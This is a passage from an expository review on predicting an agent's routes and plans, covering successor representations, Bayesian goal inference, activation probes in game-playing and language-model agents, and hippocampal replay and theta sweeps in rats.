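A second discount factor removes this ambiguity, as it did for the entry of 0.81 earlier. With γ at 0.5, the certain visit in seven steps gives an entry of 0.008, and the 53% chance of a visit at the next step gives 0.27. In general, an entry is the sum of γᵗpₜ over all delays t, where pₜ is the probability that the agent is in the state after t steps. *Learning temporal relationships between symbols with Laplace Neural Manifolds* (2023) describes the entries across a continuous range of discount factors as a Laplace transform, a standard way of encoding a function of time. Because the transform has an inverse, exact entries across that range would be enough to recover every pₜ.

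Small measurement errors can hide differences in the timing of visits. The entry for a visit that is certain to come after seven steps differs by γ⁶(1 − γ)²/2 from the entry for a visit that is equally likely to come after six or eight. This difference is largest when the discount factor γ is 0.75, where it is only 0.0056. An observer whose readings were off by 0.01 could not tell the two cases apart at any discount factor.

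Even a map with perfect timing would describe each state separately. Imagine a two-step trip where each step is spent in room A or room B. One agent visits both rooms, in either order with equal probability. Another picks one room at random and spends both steps there. At each step, each agent is equally likely to be in A or B. At the start of the trip, both rooms therefore have an entry of 0.855 for both agents when γ is 0.9, and the agents' entries also match at every other γ. The entries cannot distinguish the agent that always visits both rooms from the one that never does. If A held a key and B held the door it opens, the row could not show whether the agent would get the key, let alone whether it would do so before reaching the door.

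An observer with the whole, exact table M can recover every one-step probability, because rearranging the formula for M gives P = (I − M⁻¹)/γ. If the agent's next move depends only on its current state, these probabilities determine the probability of every possible route.

An agent with a plan breaks this condition. Suppose an agent faces two successive forks with a single square K between them, and decides in advance to turn left at both or right at both, choosing each plan half the time. The row for K has equal entries for the two exits, so an observer who relies on it will give even odds to left and right at the second fork. But anyone who saw the first turn and knew about the two plans could predict the second turn with certainty.

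### When the map goes out of date

*Learning Successor States and Goal-Dependent Values* (2021) states the formula V = MR for a fixed environment and policy, and a forecast made from M also requires both to stay fixed. Suppose food has usually been two steps down the left branch of a fork, and the agent has turned left on 95% of its trips. The entry for that square is 0.95 × 0.81, or 0.77, and the entry for the matching square on the right is 0.04. If someone then moves the food to the right and the agent starts turning right, a forecast from these entries will favor the wrong branch until M is updated.

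If the agent updates its map by temporal differences with a learning rate of 0.1, it needs seven trips to the right before the row for the fork favors that side. But the agent may turn right on the first trip. The entry for the food's new location is 0.9 from the first square on the right and 0 from the first square on the left. An agent that knows where the food is can compare these entries and choose correctly, even though the same map, read as a forecast, gives that choice a probability of 5%.

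After the environment changes, an outdated map can still predict an agent's path if the agent relies on that map. In the simulation by Russek and colleagues, the agent kept heading for a new barrier because its map was out of date. An observer who read that map would have forecast the agent's path correctly up to the barrier. The same forecast would have failed for an agent that planned with an updated one-step table.

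A map is therefore most reliable while an agent repeats its habits. But an observer needs a warning more when the agent does something new, often because it has a new goal.

### Adding the agent's goal

One remedy is to keep a separate map for each goal and weight the maps by how likely each goal is:

M(s, s′) = Σ P(g) M_g(s, s′)

Here P(g) is the probability that the agent is pursuing goal g, M_g is the map of its behavior when it pursues g, and the sum covers all the goals. At the evenly used fork, the entry for the left branch is ½ × 0.81 + ½ × 0, which is again 0.405. If new evidence raises the probability of the left goal to 0.9, the entry rises to 0.729. The map for each goal was already accurate, so only the weights had to change. The formula assumes that the agent keeps the same goal throughout the forecast period.

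An early system learned such adjustments without a list of goals. In *Machine Theory of Mind*, Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) trained an observer network to predict other agents' successor representations at three discount factors. The agents moved around small grid worlds, and each had a preferred object. Some could not see the grid, and some could see only nearby squares, with or without memory. The observer saw only the agents' behavior. It made one summary of an agent from four earlier episodes and another from the current episode so far.

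On 120 agents excluded from its training, the observer's prediction error for the successor representation was 2.04. A version without either summary had an error of 2.53. When the researchers gave the full version a different agent's long-term summary, the error rose to 3.19, which was higher than with no summaries. Each agent kept the same preference throughout, so the experiment did not test how well the observer predicts agents that change their goals.

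Yin, Lu and Mou (2025), in *Trajectory Prediction via Bayesian Intention Inference under Unknown Goals and Kinematics*, tested exactly that. Their observer has a map of shortest paths and a list of possible goals. For each goal, it measures how much of a detour the latest step was:

detour = d(x, x′) + d(x′, g) − d(x, g)

When an agent moves from x to x′, an observer can use Bayes' rule to update the probability of each goal. The observer assumes that, for a given goal, the probability of the step is proportional to e^(−α × detour), where the detour is how much longer the route through x′ is than the shortest path from x to the goal. A larger α means that the agent moves more directly.

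In a corridor with a goal at each end, a step toward a goal has a detour of 0 and a step away from it has a detour of 2. With α at 1, one step to the right raises the probability of the right-hand goal from 50% to 88%, and a second raises it to 98%. After ten such steps, an observer who assumes that goals never change would need to see ten steps back before returning to even odds. But an observer who allows a 5% chance of a new goal at every step would give the left-hand goal about a 31% probability after one step back and 78% after two.

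Yin and colleagues simulated 500 trips on a grid of 81 by 61 points with 45 possible goals. The target changed its goal after a random interval of 30 to 100 steps, and the observers predicted its position over the next 20 steps. Accuracy is the share of predictions in which the target was in the region the observer rated most likely. Log loss, explained below, also depends on the observer's confidence. A lower log loss is better.

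| Observer | Probability given to the true goal | Accuracy | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed goal and fixed α | 0.17 | 0.33 | 10.74 |
| Learns α | 0.16 | 0.34 | 8.72 |
| Allows the goal to change | 0.31 | 0.55 | 3.85 |
| Does both | 0.34 | 0.61 | 3.62 |

Most of the improvement came from allowing the goal to change. The test was favorable because the observer knew all the possible goals in advance and the simulated targets appear to have moved according to the formula the observer assumed. Yin and colleagues also demonstrated the method on a flying robot and a four-legged one.

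A network may be able to learn agents' goals when nobody can list them. In *Intention-Conditioned Flow Occupancy Models*, Zheng, Park and colleagues (2025) trained a network on unlabeled recordings of agents doing different tasks. The network infers an agent's intention from a single step, represents it as a list of numbers, and uses it to predict the agent's future states, giving later states less weight. In recordings of a robot arm, the lists for picking up a block and for putting it down formed separate clusters.

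Zheng and colleagues used these predictions to help agents learn new tasks and did not evaluate the predictions as forecasts. Their method also assumes that consecutive steps share an intention. This is usually true, but not when an agent changes its mind.

### Subgoals inside networks that predict actions

Observers who see only an agent's behavior have to wait for it to reveal a goal. Someone with access to the agent's activations might find the goal sooner, if the network represents it in a readable form. In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025) found readable subgoals in networks trained without subgoal labels.

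The networks learned from recordings of agents that visited colored squares in a certain order. In one environment, the agent moved around a 7-by-7 grid with eight colored squares and four walls. In the other, a simulated four-legged robot controlled eight joints to walk between four colored squares. The recordings contained observations and actions but no rewards or goals.

The networks were trained mainly to predict the next action, but they were also trained to predict the next observation. Some grid models that received very little of this additional training failed to develop usable subgoals. Kobayashi and colleagues suspect that this failure is specific to their environment, but the results do not show that training on action prediction alone is enough to produce usable subgoals.

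In the grid, each subgoal was one of four pairs of squares to visit in order, so a guess would be right about 25% of the time. Linear probes identified the current subgoal with about 30% accuracy in early layers and about 50% from the middle of the network onward. The probability they assigned to the correct subgoal rose as the agent made more moves. The network was therefore inferring another agent's goal from its behavior, much as Yin and colleagues' observer does. These results do not show that activations reveal a goal before behavior does.

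To test whether the networks could act on subgoals, Kobayashi and colleagues froze them and trained a small controller for each subgoal. Each controller changes the activations e in one layer to e + Ue, where U is a matrix. When the researchers switched the controllers on in the right order, the networks completed new and longer sequences with a high success rate. In the grid, these sequences had 12 squares, twice as many as in training. Each controller stayed on for many steps while the network chose the individual moves.

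The controllers learned from labeled examples, so they may have contributed some of the skill. But a simple linear change is unlikely to contain everything needed to control eight joints while walking around walls, and the frozen network probably supplied most of that ability. Controllers worked best near the middle of the network, although probes could still decode the subgoals in later layers, so a layer where an observer can read a goal is not always a good place to change it.

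Kobayashi and colleagues then trained another network to produce controllers without labels and to decide when to switch between them. Its switches closely matched the moments when the agent's subgoal changed. But during training this network saw each recording from beginning to end, so the match is not a forecast.

They also tested individual controllers from this network in the robot environment. Switching one on partway through a trip raised the share of trips that reached the controller's target from 23% to 36%. For a pair of squares that the robot had never visited in that order during training, success rose from 10% to 24%. The controllers influenced behavior, but most attempts still failed.

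These small models were trained on narrow data from a grid and a simulated robot, so they are weak evidence about large language models. The researchers also did not use the subgoals to forecast routes. An observer could do so by using a probe's output as P(g) in the weighted sum of maps, and would then need to check whether this improved the forecasts.

### Scoring a forecast

If a forecast gives probability p to what happens, its log loss is −ln p. For a yes-or-no event, its Brier score is (1 − p)². Lower is better for both. Even odds always give a log loss of 0.69 and a Brier score of 0.25, while a wrong forecast made with 99% confidence gives 4.61 and 0.98. Log loss has no upper limit, so it suits cases where false confidence is dangerous. A few bad errors have less effect on an average Brier score.

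Both measures reward observers for reporting the probabilities they actually believe. If an agent turns left on 70% of its trips, an observer who always says "70% left" has an average Brier score of 0.21, and one who always says "100% left" has a worse score of 0.30. Both observers have the same accuracy, because both name left as the more likely side.

A score should also be reported with its lead time, the number of steps between the forecast and the event. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) used probes to predict the next several actions of an agent built on GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. The best probe predicted the next action correctly 66% of the time, using activations recorded after the model had written out its reasoning. These activations gave better results than those from before the reasoning for sequences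 of up to four actions, but worse results for five or more. A test at a single lead time would have missed this reversal.

The baseline there was random guessing among four actions, which is easy to beat. If an agent tends to walk in straight lines, predicting that it will repeat its last move will do much better than chance without any access to activations. *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering* (2026) compared its probes with random predictions and with the average for the whole dataset, neither of which uses what the model has written so far.

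Chung and colleagues used a stronger baseline, a predictor given the current state and action. In one test, it predicted whether the agent would step on a randomly chosen blue square within five steps. For two types of agent without explicit search, adding the agent's activations to the predictor's inputs did not improve these forecasts. The blue square had no effect on reward, so representing it probably would not have helped the agents.

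Even this baseline had no access to the agent's earlier moves, which can reveal a goal. To show that activations add information, a forecast based on them should be more accurate than the forecast of an observer who has seen all of the agent's behavior up to that point. At a fork, such an observer may have no evidence of which way the agent will go until it turns, so the comparison has to be made before the turn.

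The choice of test trips can also reverse the result. Take the agent that turned left on 95% of its trips, and suppose a probe identifies its goal correctly 90% of the time. After a change of goal, the agent always turns right. The average log loss of each forecast made before the turn would be:

| Forecast | Ordinary trips | After the goal changes |
|---|---|---|
| Even odds | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Past habits | 0.20 | 3.00 |
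| Goal probe | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Habits and probe combined by Bayes' rule | 0.12 | 1.54 |

If only one trip in 100 followed a change of goal, forecasts from past habits would still have a better average score than the probe's (0.23 against 0.33, where lower is better). The combined forecast would have the best average, 0.13, even though it does worse than even odds after a change because the old habits outweigh the probe. Allowing for a possible change of goal, as Yin and colleagues do, would reduce the weight of those habits. A fair test would include many trips on which the goal has just changed and report their scores separately.

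## Predicting an animal's route from its brain activity

Neuroscientists can record many place cells at once while a rat decides where to go, then compare the places the cells' activity represents with the places the rat visits next. Some of this activity predicts the route, but some has almost no relation to it, even just before a choice.

### Turning spikes into positions

Each time a neuron fires, it produces a brief electrical pulse called a spike. To read positions from spikes, researchers first measure how often each place cell fires in each part of the maze as the animal moves around. A program called a decoder then finds the position that best explains the spikes in a short window of time. Pfeiffer and Foster (2013), in *Hippocampal place cell sequences depict future paths to remembered goals*, used the formula

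P(x | n) ∝ [Π fᵢ(x)^nᵢ] × e^(−τ Σ fᵢ(x)).

Here fᵢ(x) is cell i's usual firing rate at position x, nᵢ is the number of spikes it fired in the window, and τ is the length of the window. The product and the sum run over all the cells.

Suppose a rat is on the stem of a T-shaped maze. One cell usually fires 20 times a second in the left arm and once a second in the right arm, and another cell does the reverse. If the first cell fires once within 20 milliseconds and the second stays silent, the left arm is 20 times as likely as the right. The formula does not use the previous estimate, so the decoded position can jump into the left arm while the rat is still on the stem.

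While a rat moves, its hippocampus has a theta rhythm of about 6 to 12 cycles a second. In each cycle, place cells fire in order, from those with fields at or behind the rat to those with fields ahead of it, so the decoded position appears to sweep forward. This pattern is called a theta sequence. When the rat rests or sleeps, place cells sometimes fire in the order of a whole path, which is called replay. Replay usually occurs during a burst of fast activity called a sharp-wave ripple. The replays that Pfeiffer and Foster analyzed lasted about a tenth of a second on average and covered between 40 centimeters and 2 meters.

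A decoder returns a position even when the spikes are random. Pfeiffer and Foster therefore reassigned the place fields among the cells 5,000 times for each replay. For each of the 2,028 replays, at most 2% of the shuffled versions formed a path that met the same criteria as the original.

### Sweeps ahead of a moving animal

In 2007 Johnson and Redish reported that when rats reached a choice point in a maze, the position decoded from their hippocampal activity swept down one path and then the other. The decoded position was ahead of the rat more often than behind it, so the sweeps probably didn't just reflect where the rat had been. An observer could use them to tell which options the rat might be considering, but not which one it would take.

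Kay, Chung and colleagues (2019) found that representations of two upcoming paths in the hippocampus could alternate regularly, eight times a second (*Constant sub-second cycling between representations of possible futures in the hippocampus*). If the alternation is even, predicting the route from a single sweep is no better than chance. Neuroscience News' *Brain's 'GPS system' toggles between present and possible future paths* adds that the alternation grew stronger near the decision point but did not appear to control the choice.

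The length of a sweep can be more informative. In *Hippocampal theta sequences reflect current goals*, Wikenheiser and Redish (2015) found that sweeps reached farther ahead when rats were traveling to more distant goals, which helped predict the destination. On arrival, the sweeps reached about equally far wherever the rat had started, so their length seems to depend on the distance still to go, not the distance already covered.

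On most mazes, a rat runs straight toward its goal, so a sweep toward the goal is also a sweep in the direction of movement. Yu, Ji and colleagues (2026) separated the two directions in *Hippocampal theta sweeps indicate goal direction during navigation*, using recordings from rats on a maze of 61 hexagonal platforms. A rat waited on one platform for about ten seconds until two neighboring platforms rose, then stepped onto one of them. At least one of the two was closer to the goal, but the rat often had to move at an angle to the direction of the goal.

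The 137,651 sweeps in five rats pointed mainly toward the goal, even when the rat was moving sideways or away from it. Before the platforms rose, the rat could not know which steps would be available, and the direction of the sweeps did not correlate significantly with its next movement. An observer could therefore decode the goal from the sweeps, but would have to combine it with the available platforms to predict the next step, much as Yin and colleagues' observer combines a possible goal with a map of shortest paths.

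The sweeps also pointed toward the goal more consistently before correct choices than before mistakes. This difference remained after Yu and colleagues controlled for distance from the goal, which mattered because rats made more mistakes when they were far away. The evidence is modest, with a one-sided p-value of 0.03 across five rats, and a difference between averages does not show how often an observer could predict a single choice.

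The goal stayed in one place during the main recordings, so someone who had watched earlier trials would have known where it was. In another test, experimenters moved the goal and retrained the rats. In the four rats that learned the new location, sweeps favored it over the old one.

Yu and colleagues also analyzed 85,210 sweeps from Pfeiffer and Foster's rats, and found that the sweeps were more biased toward the goal when the rats were returning to a known reward than when searching for an unknown one. But goal-directed sweeps may not occur in every task. *Spatial Learning Drives Rapid Goal Representation in Hippocampal Ripples* (2022) reports that ripples quickly came to represent goals as rats learned, but theta sequences were not goal-oriented.

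### Replay before a journey

Pfeiffer and Foster tested four rats in an open arena with many possible routes. The arena was two meters square and had 36 small wells in the floor. One well, called Home, repeatedly provided liquid chocolate. After drinking there, a rat had to find chocolate in a randomly chosen well and then return to Home for the next reward. Home moved to a new well each day. For the first 19 trials, the random well was always a new one, so every return trip had a new combination of start and goal.

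The researchers recorded up to 250 hippocampal neurons at once. When a rat paused away from Home, its replays ended at Home more often than at any other well. Time spent at Home could not explain this, because wells where the rat had spent longer did not show the same effect.

To compare replays with actual routes, Pfeiffer and Foster drew circles around the rat and measured the angle between the points where the replay and the rat's path crossed each circle. Replays away from Home were closely aligned with the path the rat was about to take, and much less so with the path it had just taken. This was also true during the first 19 trials. The rats did not tend to face their future path during these replays, so the direction they were facing does not explain the alignment.

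An observer who knew the task could have predicted these return trips Home without recording any neurons, so the rat's trips to other places are the most informative. Before those trips, too, replays matched the upcoming path better than the past one, and they represented Home less strongly. The replays therefore contained information about the current trip that always predicting Home would miss. But these results are averages over many replays, and many individual forecasts could still be wrong even if the average match is close.

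### Replay that did not predict the choice

Gillespie, Astudillo Maya and colleagues (2021), in *Hippocampal replay reflects specific past experiences rather than a plan for subsequent choice*, reached a different conclusion. Their four rats ran a maze with eight arms, only one of which provided a large reward at any time. On each trial, a rat visited a home port, held its nose in a central port for 2 to 20 seconds, and then chose an arm. After the rat had collected 4 to 15 rewards from one arm, the reward moved without warning, and the rat had to search for it again.

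This design separated the last arm visited, the next arm, the current goal and the previous goal, which are often the same place in simpler tasks. The enforced wait gave the rats plenty of time to replay their options before each choice.

While the rats were searching, the arm they replayed most often before a choice was the previous goal. It accounted for about 20% of arm replays, compared with the 12.5% expected if all eight arms were equally likely. In these trials, only two of the four rats replayed the arm they were about to choose more often than expected by chance. The rats stopped visiting an old goal within a few trials, but they kept replaying it for at least two further rounds of searching and reward.

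Replay was also of little use for identifying mistakes. Gillespie and colleagues used a statistical model to distinguish correct choices from errors by the number of replays of each of the four kinds of arm, and it performed close to chance. They also found no consistent difference between correct choices and errors when they looked only at the last replay before each choice, or only at replays that ran outward into an arm. Once a rat had found the reward, an observer could have predicted its choices far better by assuming that it would return to the same arm.

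*Enhanced Reactivation of Remapping Place Cells during Aversive Learning* provides a smaller example from a maze with safe arms and arms where rats received shocks. Most replays took place at the reward site between trials and did not favor either kind of arm. In one rat, the only two replays just before a choice represented a path up a shock arm, and the rat then took the safe arm.

### Do the tasks explain the conflict?

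Gillespie and colleagues suggest that earlier studies did not separate the next destination from places that had often provided reward. In their task, replay of the current goal became reliably more common only after a rat had received at least five rewards there. In Pfeiffer and Foster's arena, Home was both the usual destination and the only well with repeated rewards. Reward history could therefore explain why replays so often ended there, but not why replays before trips to other places matched those trips.

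They also found that their rats replayed the arm they had just visited less often than chance, which makes the comparison between past and future paths less convincing. If Pfeiffer and Foster's rats also avoided replaying their most recent path, the replays would match the future path better than the past one even without planning. But Pfeiffer and Foster also compared the replays with randomly selected ones shifted to the rat's location, and the alignment with the future path was well above this baseline. Avoiding the recent path can therefore explain only part of their result.

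The tasks also required different things of the rats. In the open arena, a rat had to find a new route across familiar ground. In the eight-arm maze, it had to remember which of eight familiar corridors to enter, and it may not have needed to replay the route. Results from people support the idea that replay depends on whether it is needed. In *Distinct replay signatures for prospective decision-making and memory preservation*, Wimmer, Liu and colleagues (2023) found more replay of possible future paths before a choice when planning was more useful. After people learned the outcome, replay favored paths they had recently visited less often.

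Timing alone cannot explain why the two rat studies disagree, because Gillespie and colleagues found replay of old goals even before the choice. However, they examined ripples, and a plan might appear in another kind of brain activity. According to *Mental exploration of future choices during immobility theta oscillations*, theta sequences can also occur while a rat stands still, and in a memory task they represented the next choice in particular. Ripples were rare in those recordings and tended to represent places the rat visited often.

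The two main studies therefore conflict less than their titles suggest. Replay can predict a route when an animal has to work one out, but a replay that comes just before a choice is not necessarily a plan.

### A fixed map and a changing signal

In the successful cases, researchers first measured where each cell fires, then used this map to interpret activity that changed from trip to trip. The map alone would not have revealed the destination. Pfeiffer and Foster's rats used the same arena every day, but when Home moved, their replays led to its new location. A map that ignores temporary changes can even help, as it did for Duvelle and colleagues' decoder, which still worked after a door was locked.

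The map also need not be a successor representation. *Left-right-alternating theta sweeps in the entorhinal-hippocampal spatial map* (2024) describes sweeps into places the animal had never visited and could not reach. A successor representation learned from experience would have entries of zero for those places, so a spatial map fits this result better. Likewise, replays on the platform maze tended to point toward the goal, although the rats never traveled there in a straight line.

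These sweeps also give reason not to treat every sweep as an intention. They alternated between left and right from one theta cycle to the next and continued during REM sleep. Their directions could reflect an efficient way of scanning the surroundings. Yu and colleagues built a model that produces the same alternation by default and sweeps toward a goal when it receives an additional signal about the goal's direction. To infer a goal from a sweep, an observer would need to know whether that signal was present. Attention could complicate this further, because it is unclear whether sweeps toward goals and sweeps toward objects of attention come from different mechanisms, as The Transmitter's *New findings begin to resolve theta sweep debate* reports.

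An animal's route can sometimes be predicted without relying on a brief event at the moment of choice, because many cells fire at different rates on the same stretch of track depending on the trip. In *Multiple time-scales of decision-making in the hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, more than a third of hippocampal cells and over a fifth of prefrontal cells strongly preferred either left or right trips. A decoder could identify the choice well above chance even on the stem shared by both trips. The activity of these cells resembles the finer map that separated trips to C from trips to D.

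Such firing can appear before a rat sets off. *Place cells on a maze encode routes rather than destinations* reports that the activity of an average of only 11 cells at a time, recorded in the start box, predicted the coming route better than chance. Activity differed between two routes to the same goal, so it reflected the route and not just the destination. *Neuronal signature of spatial decision-making during navigation by freely moving rats* reports a longer lead time. About five seconds before a rat left its start box, activity corresponded to the correct goal and the path to it.

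As with Fang and Stachenfeld's simulated agents, activity that predicts an animal's next turn may be a memory of its last one if the task links the two. It may also be a response to a cue. In *Rhythmic coordination and ensemble dynamics in the hippocampal-prefrontal network*, an odor signaled which way rats should go, and their brain activity diverged within a few hundred milliseconds of smelling it. Someone who knew the odor could have made much the same forecast. The recordings would improve on that forecast most on trials where the rat chose the wrong side.

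### Future steps in the prefrontal cortex

A sweep or a replay shows places one after another. The prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain important for flexible behavior, may hold several future steps at the same time.

*A cellular basis for mapping behavioural structure* (2024) reports recordings from the medial frontal cortex of seven mice that learned three new tasks on each recording day. Most neurons (74%) were tuned to how far the mouse had progressed toward its next reward, largely regardless of where the reward was. These signals alone could help an observer forecast when a mouse would reach its next reward, but not the reward's location.

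Other signals do represent places. *A mechanistic theory of planning in prefrontal cortex* (Jensen, Doohan et al., 2026) describes findings from mice and monkeys that had to carry out a sequence of actions. Different groups of neurons simultaneously represented the present location, the next one, and the locations after that. With each action, the pattern moved forward by one step. An observer who knew which group stood for which step could in principle read the whole sequence at once. But the animals had learned these sequences, so the activity could be a memory of what comes next rather than a newly computed plan.

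Jensen and colleagues propose that similar circuits could also compute a plan. In their model, r(δ, i) is the activity of neurons that represent being in location i after δ steps. The activity settles when

r(δ, i) ∝ e^(βR(δ, i)) × [Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ r(δ − 1, j)] × [Σₖ Aₖᵢ r(δ + 1, k)].

R is the reward expected in that location at that step, and β sets how much rewards matter. Aᵢⱼ is 1 if the agent can move from j to i, and 0 otherwise. A location therefore becomes active if it is rewarding at the right time, reachable from an active location one step earlier, and connected to an active location one step later.

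Suppose food is two steps down the left branch of a fork. The reward activates "at the food in two steps", which then supports, and is supported by, "in the left branch in one step". Activity for the right branch gets no such support and fades.

Unlike a row of a successor representation, this model keeps future times separate, so it can plan to meet a moving target. An agent with a successor representation averages the target's positions over the trip and misses it. Separating times would not by itself show which locations belong to the same path, as with the two agents in rooms A and B. The model largely avoids this problem by settling on one path, though when two separate routes led to the goal, activity for both competed at first.

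Jensen and colleagues tested whether recurrent networks would learn this solution on their own by training them to choose the best next action. In the hardest task, every location had a different reward at every step. The networks saw the rewards only before they started to move, so they had to keep information about future steps in memory.

Linear decoders could predict the networks' later locations from their activations, even when the decoders had not seen the current location in training. A decoder trained to read the location two steps ahead at one point in the trip also worked at other points, as expected from the conveyor belt model. The connections between groups for successive steps had a correlation of 0.91 with the layout of the maze, compared with 0.72 for other mazes. Strongly stimulating the activity for one location on the second-best path switched the whole representation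 to that path, but the representation returned to the best path when the stimulation stopped.

No one has done the same test in animals, and Jensen and colleagues write that existing data cannot test their theory. Recordings showing that brain activity represents several steps at once would not be enough to confirm it, because other models can produce the same pattern. Donnarumma, Parr and colleagues (2026), in *Inferential planning in the frontal cortex*, reproduced it with a model that infers actions from sensory evidence and goals.

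Networks trained on simpler tasks, with a single fixed or moving goal, did not reliably develop a readable representation of their future steps. They could reach the goal without one, using less activity and weaker connections. Jensen and colleagues suggest that animals may do the same in many laboratory tasks, in which case a decoder may have no multistep plan to find.

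## Reading plans inside game-playing agents

In the puzzle Sokoban, an agent moves around a small grid and must push four boxes onto four targets. It can push boxes but not pull them, so one careless push into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable. An agent that reliably solves unfamiliar puzzles therefore probably works out some of its moves ahead of time, which makes it a good place to look for a plan.

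### A Sokoban agent without a world model

Bush and colleagues studied a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC, a type of agent that Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. Their agent learned by trial and error over 250 million moves and solved 97.3% of new puzzles. Unlike MuZero, it has no separate model of the environment and no search program. But earlier DRC agents solved more puzzles when researchers made them stand still for a few steps first, as if they used the time to plan.

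The network runs through its three layers three times before each move, and each pass is called a tick. In every layer, the network's memory holds 32 activations for each of the board's 64 squares, so the memory has the same spatial layout as the board.

Bush and colleagues guessed that a plan would consist of facts about squares. They chose the direction from which the agent will next enter a square and the direction in which it will next push a box off that square. Each has five possible values, the four directions and "never". "Never" means not at any point in the rest of the episode, so the predictions have no fixed horizon. The researchers could fill in the correct values only after each episode had ended, because they depend on what the agent goes on to do.

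The smallest linear probe reads just the 32 activations for the square in question and has 160 weights. A larger one reads a three-by-three patch and has 1,440. As a baseline, the researchers trained the same probes on the board itself. "Never" is the right answer for most squares, so plain accuracy would flatter a probe that always gave it. They used the F1 score instead, which combines the share of a probe's positive answers that are right with the share of true cases it finds. Averaged over the five answers, the scores for the second layer were:

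| Probe reads | Next entry by the agent | Next push of a box |
|---|---|---|
| Activations, one square | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Board, one square | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| Activations, three-by-three patch | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Board, three-by-three patch | 0.46 | 0.52 |

Widening the view helps the board probe much more than the activation probe, so the network seems to store each fact at the square it concerns. However, the board probe is a limited baseline because a linear probe cannot solve Sokoban. Its poor score shows only that the answers are hard to read from the board, and a more capable observer might still work them out without the activations.

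### How the plan forms and changes

The probes' predictions, drawn as arrows on the board, usually form routes from boxes to targets. Bush and colleagues observed several routes growing at once from tick to tick, forward from boxes and backward from targets, until the two ends met. This resembles bidirectional search, a standard planning method that saves work by searching from both ends.

Some early routes were impossible and soon disappeared. In one puzzle, the first plan pushed a box down into a corridor, which would have cut the agent off from another box and target. A longer route replaced it within a few ticks. In other puzzles, two boxes at first had routes to the same target, until one route switched to a different target. When the researchers added a wall across a planned route mid-episode, a new route appeared. When they removed a wall and opened a shortcut, the plan changed in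 some puzzles but not in others. They picked these cases as illustrations, so the examples don't show how often the agent revises a plan.

In 1,000 episodes, Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for the first five steps, which gave it 15 ticks before its first move. On average, the decoded plan matched the agent's later behavior better as the ticks went by, so forecasts based on the plan at the first tick will be wrong more often than later ones.

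Another test used puzzles with a tempting first push that blocks a corridor, leaving a box stranded at the far end. The agent solved at least half of the puzzles without extra time when the corridor was two squares long, but needed three steps of standing still to do so when it was 14 squares long. One would expect this if the search has to work back from the far end before the blocked entrance affects the plan.

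### Making the agent take the longer route

To test whether the agent uses these representations, Bush and colleagues built 200 puzzles in which it could walk to the boxes by a short or a long path, and 200 in which it could push one box along a short or a long route. Without intervention, it took the short option. The researchers then used the probes' weights to alter its activations, adding the pattern for "never" to squares on the short route and the pattern for the appropriate direction to the first square of the long one. An intervention counted as a success only if the agent solved the puzzle by the longer route.

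| Layer changed | Agent's path | Agent's path, random pattern | Box's route | Box's route, random pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Second | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Third | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Interventions can also improve the agent's play. The agent solved none of another 200 corridor puzzles when it had no time to stand still, because it always made the push that blocks the entrance. Adding an arrow for entering the corridor, or for pushing the box out of the way, let it solve puzzles it would otherwise have failed. Damaging a network rarely improves its play, so this is strong evidence that the arrows are a plan and not just a readable by-product.

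### Why a probe for the next ten moves fails

Bush and colleagues tried the obvious way to forecast an agent's moves, which is to train a separate probe for each move, from 1 to 10 steps ahead. Each probe read a layer's activations for the whole board and had 10,240 weights, 64 times as many as the smallest probes for single squares. These probes predicted the moves only slightly better than similar probes that read the board itself. From this test alone, one might have concluded that the agent had hardly any plan.

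The network stores routes over squares, not a numbered list of moves. Getting the third move from the routes requires finding the agent, following its first two moves and looking at the square it has reached. That square differs from board to board, but a linear probe gives each activation the same weight on every board, so the probe can fail to recover the third move even when the network contains that information.

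A corridor of five squares, numbered from left to right, shows how different the two formats are. Suppose the agent is in square 3 and will visit both ends. The table gives the direction from which it will next enter each square:

| Plan | Moves | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left end first | L L R R R R | right | right | left | left | left |
| Right end first | R R L L L L | right | right | right | left | left |

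The plans differ in all six moves but in only one of the five squares. A probe that got only square 3 wrong would be 80% accurate, yet a forecast based on it would get every move wrong. High accuracy on squares therefore does not guarantee a good forecast of moves. The order can be recovered here because an agent that will next enter square 3 from the left must first go left. In a full puzzle with four boxes and crossing paths, telling which route comes first is often much harder.

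Probes were also moderately worse at predicting the direction in which the agent will next leave a square than the direction from which it will enter, although the exit direction would be more convenient for a forecaster. Errors add up along a route, so if each predicted direction had an independent 95% chance of being right, a 20-square route would be completely right only 36% of the time.

### Reading the plan without a probe

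In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) analyzed a similar DRC network in more detail. This network was trained for 2 billion steps and has three layers, each with 32 channels. A channel is a grid with one activation for each square of the board. They inspected all 96 channels and found 59 that represent paths. In a channel for pushing boxes to the right, for example, a high activation at a square means that a box there will move right. An observer can read such a channel directly after correcting for any offset, since many of the grids are shifted a square or two from the board.

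The channels also give some information about timing. Short-term channels predict moves up to about 10 steps ahead, and long-term channels roughly 10 to 50 steps ahead. If two boxes will cross the same square in different directions, a short-term channel represents the first push and a long-term channel the second. After the first push, a short-term channel represents the second. The channels therefore retain information about the later push, which a probe for only the next push would miss.

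Taufeeque and colleagues tested whether the network depends on these channels by erasing the information the channels carried from one computation to the next. Erasing the 59 path channels cut the share of puzzles solved by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels cut it by 41.3%, so the number of channels does not explain the difference.

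Taufeeque and colleagues also tried to make the agent take a different action from the one it was about to take. Changing the box channels worked 86.3% of the time, compared with 82.5% for a probe. For the agent's own movements, the figures were 53.2% and 20.7%. They attribute the probes' lower scores to the weight the probes give to channels that merely correlate with the plan. Such a probe can still forecast well under familiar conditions, but its forecasts might fail if the correlation changed.

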